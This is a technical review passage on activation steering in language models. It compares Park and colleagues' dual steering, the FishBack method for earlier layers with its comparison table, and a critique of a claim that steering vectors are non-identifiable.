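Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a target value of w·h with the smallest change in the probabilities, as measured by the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones, KL(p_h₀, p_h). Suppose h minimizes this divergence among all context vectors with the target value. The gradient of the divergence with respect to h is m(h) − m(h₀). At a minimum under this constraint, the gradient must be a multiple of w, which is the condition for dual steering.

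Dual steering minimizes the total change, including the change we want. Showing that it also minimizes the unwanted part requires two more assumptions. The value of w·h must determine how probability divides between the two values of the concept, and that division must be the same in every word pair. If "mother" is twice as likely as "father", "queen" must be twice as likely as "king". Without token biases, the two assumptions can hold across all the context vectors in the theorem only if every pair's difference vector equals w in length as well as direction. This is a stronger condition than parallel difference vectors, and those of real word pairs are only approximately parallel.

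The algorithm reaches the target through many small steps:

1. Compute F(h) from the current probabilities.
2. Solve (F(h) + λI)v = w for v, where I is the identity matrix and λ is 0.005.
3. Move h a short fixed distance along v, and start again.

The algorithm adds λI to F(h) because F(h) is often nearly singular. If "father" and "uncle" have almost all the probability, the unembedding vectors of the likely tokens don't vary in the direction from "father" to "mother", and no small step moves the mean that way. In such directions v is close to w/λ, so the algorithm behaves like Euclidean steering until the target words become likely enough to affect F(h).

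The λI term also makes the algorithm depend on A, although the ideal path does not. Picozzi tested a similar update under changes of coordinates. The direction agreed to within 10⁻¹² when the added term changed with the coordinates, but it changed substantially when the term was reset to the identity. Adding λK instead of λI would avoid this dependence.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. They took Gemma's context vectors from 10,000 web texts. With Claude's help, they built over 300 word pairs for changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English to French. For MetaCLIP-2, they used the vectors of a fixed set of images as unembedding vectors. Their only baseline was Euclidean steering along the same direction.

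Euclidean and dual steering both pushed the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs, the distribution over everything else, and the ranking within it. The paper shows these comparisons as curves, without a table of effect sizes. In one example, Euclidean steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" moved a lot of probability to the word "to" along the way. In another, steering a caption from cat to dog briefly made a picture of a cat with a dog the top match.

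The experiments used two directions for each concept. The difference between two average values of m(h) transforms by A, so it is a probe direction. The difference between two average context vectors transforms by A⁻ᵀ, so it is already a steering vector, and dual steering makes the reverse type error by treating it as a probe direction. This may help explain why Euclidean steering did fairly well with the difference between context vectors, keeping the total probability of the word pairs steady for several concepts, although even then it could disturb the ranking of the other tokens.

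Park and colleagues also checked the proof's assumption that w·h determines the concept's probability. The assumption failed, since at the same value of w·h, dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. The proof therefore doesn't fully cover the experiments, though dual steering still did better in them.

### Steering at earlier layers

Most steering changes activations in the middle layers of a network. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to these layers with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the final context vector with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. A small step Δ at that layer becomes JΔ at the last one, so the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the step is about ½ΔᵀJᵀF(h)JΔ. The probe direction becomes Jᵀw, and the steering vector is the pseudo-inverse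 of JᵀF(h)J times Jᵀw, again with a small term added for stability.

The experiments tested steering on three verb changes, such as "run" to "running", in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared methods at the same concept probability by measuring the divergence among tokens outside the concept. The table gives the median ratio of the competitor's divergence to FishBack's, and the share of cases in which FishBack's divergence was lower.

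| Competitor | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Activation addition | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best competitor in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

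The fourth row isolates the contribution of the metric, which is moderate. In the last row, some simpler method did at least as well in about a third of the cases, but there would be no way to know in advance which one to use. The results for the two larger models exclude the deepest layer tested. The experiments also cover only three kinds of verb ending, which is a narrow sample of concepts.

I think neither contrastive activation addition nor activation addition strictly assumes a Euclidean space, although Wang and colleagues say both do. Both methods add differences between activations. These differences transform as activations do under a change of basis, and they need no inner product unless someone normalizes them. The weakness of both methods is that such a difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, even features unrelated to the concept.

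The best steering vector depends on the context because F(h) and J do. Picozzi averages the metric over a set of reference prompts to get reusable updates, and reports that these transfer to new prompts and disturb the model's behavior on the reference prompts less than Euclidean updates do.

### The claim that steering vectors are not identifiable

The ambiguity described so far is between equivalent networks, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are ambiguous even within one fixed network. Let J_o be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. If J_o v₀ = 0, then the steering vectors v and v + v₀ change the logits equally, at least to first order, so we cannot distinguish them by observing the outputs.

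The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a nonzero v₀ exists. This requires J_o to have rank below d, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts are varied, and J_o has rank at least 1. J_o also changes with the prompt, so a vector that is undetectable on every prompt must lie in the null space of J_o for every prompt.

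At the last layer, different steering vectors have different effects on the output if the diversity condition holds, meaning that the difference vectors u_a − u_b span the space. Adding v changes the log-odds of token a against token b by v·(u_a − u_b), and these changes determine v. In earlier layers, a direction can have no effect on the output. In GPT-2, for example, LayerNorm cancels any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) added to the running sum. But this is only one dimension out of 768, and RMSNorm doesn't cancel it.

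Venkatesh and Kurapath believe the null space is very large because the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But they measured this on 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions. More importantly, steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still change the output. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those that don't affect the output.

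In their main test, they added random vectors of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector v, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifiers scored the resulting text for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between steering with and without the extra vector was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. However, they computed v by averaging over 50 prompt pairs and did not rescale it. If v was much longer than 1, the added vector could have had little effect simply because it was small by comparison.

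The paper also compares v with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Similar scores from vectors that point in partly opposite directions may mean that neither vector changed the score much, although the paper presents the result as striking evidence that they are equivalent.

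The paper's own logit measurements count against a null space. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved them by another 40.9. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the orthogonal vector's effect was between 54% and 105% of the effect of v. (These are raw logits, not centred ones, so a common change to all of them may account for part of each distance.)

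Venkatesh and Kurapath instead stress that the orthogonal vector moved the logits less than a random vector did. But the random vector in that comparison replaced v rather than being added to it, so its distance also includes the loss of v's effect. If orthogonal vectors were no different from random ones, we would expect that distance to be about √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 60, and the paper reports 57.8.

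The tests show that a score for one trait can stay about the same when the steering vector and the model's other outputs change. This casts doubt on claims based only on such a score. The tests don't show that the extra vectors changed nothing observable.

### What successful steering shows

Despite these objections, Euclidean steering often works in practice. At the last layer, adding αw to h with α > 0 raises the target w·h by α‖w‖², which is positive in every equivalent version of the model, whatever its coordinates. Adding any other vector that has a positive dot product with w would also raise w·h.

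In the original three-token example, adding either (0.5, −0.5) or (1, 0) raises the log-odds of a against b by 1. But the first vector raises the log-odds of a against c by 0.5, while the second raises them by 2. A test that scores only a against b can't distinguish the two vectors, so success on that test can't show that either one is the model's direction for the contrast between a and b.

Successful steering at an earlier layer is stronger evidence about the network, because the later layers could have cancelled the change and didn't. It still shows only that the vector is sufficient to produce the effect, and the model may not use that direction when it processes ordinary text.

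This may not matter to someone who just wants more formal prose, since they can tune the strength and read the output. Park and colleagues also point out that Euclidean steering is least likely to cause side effects when the concept's word pairs already have nearly all the probability. A claim that the vector represents formality needs evidence about side effects. That evidence should show how much else changes when different vectors produce the same change in formality, how this compares with random vectors of the same length, and whether the result is stable across training runs.
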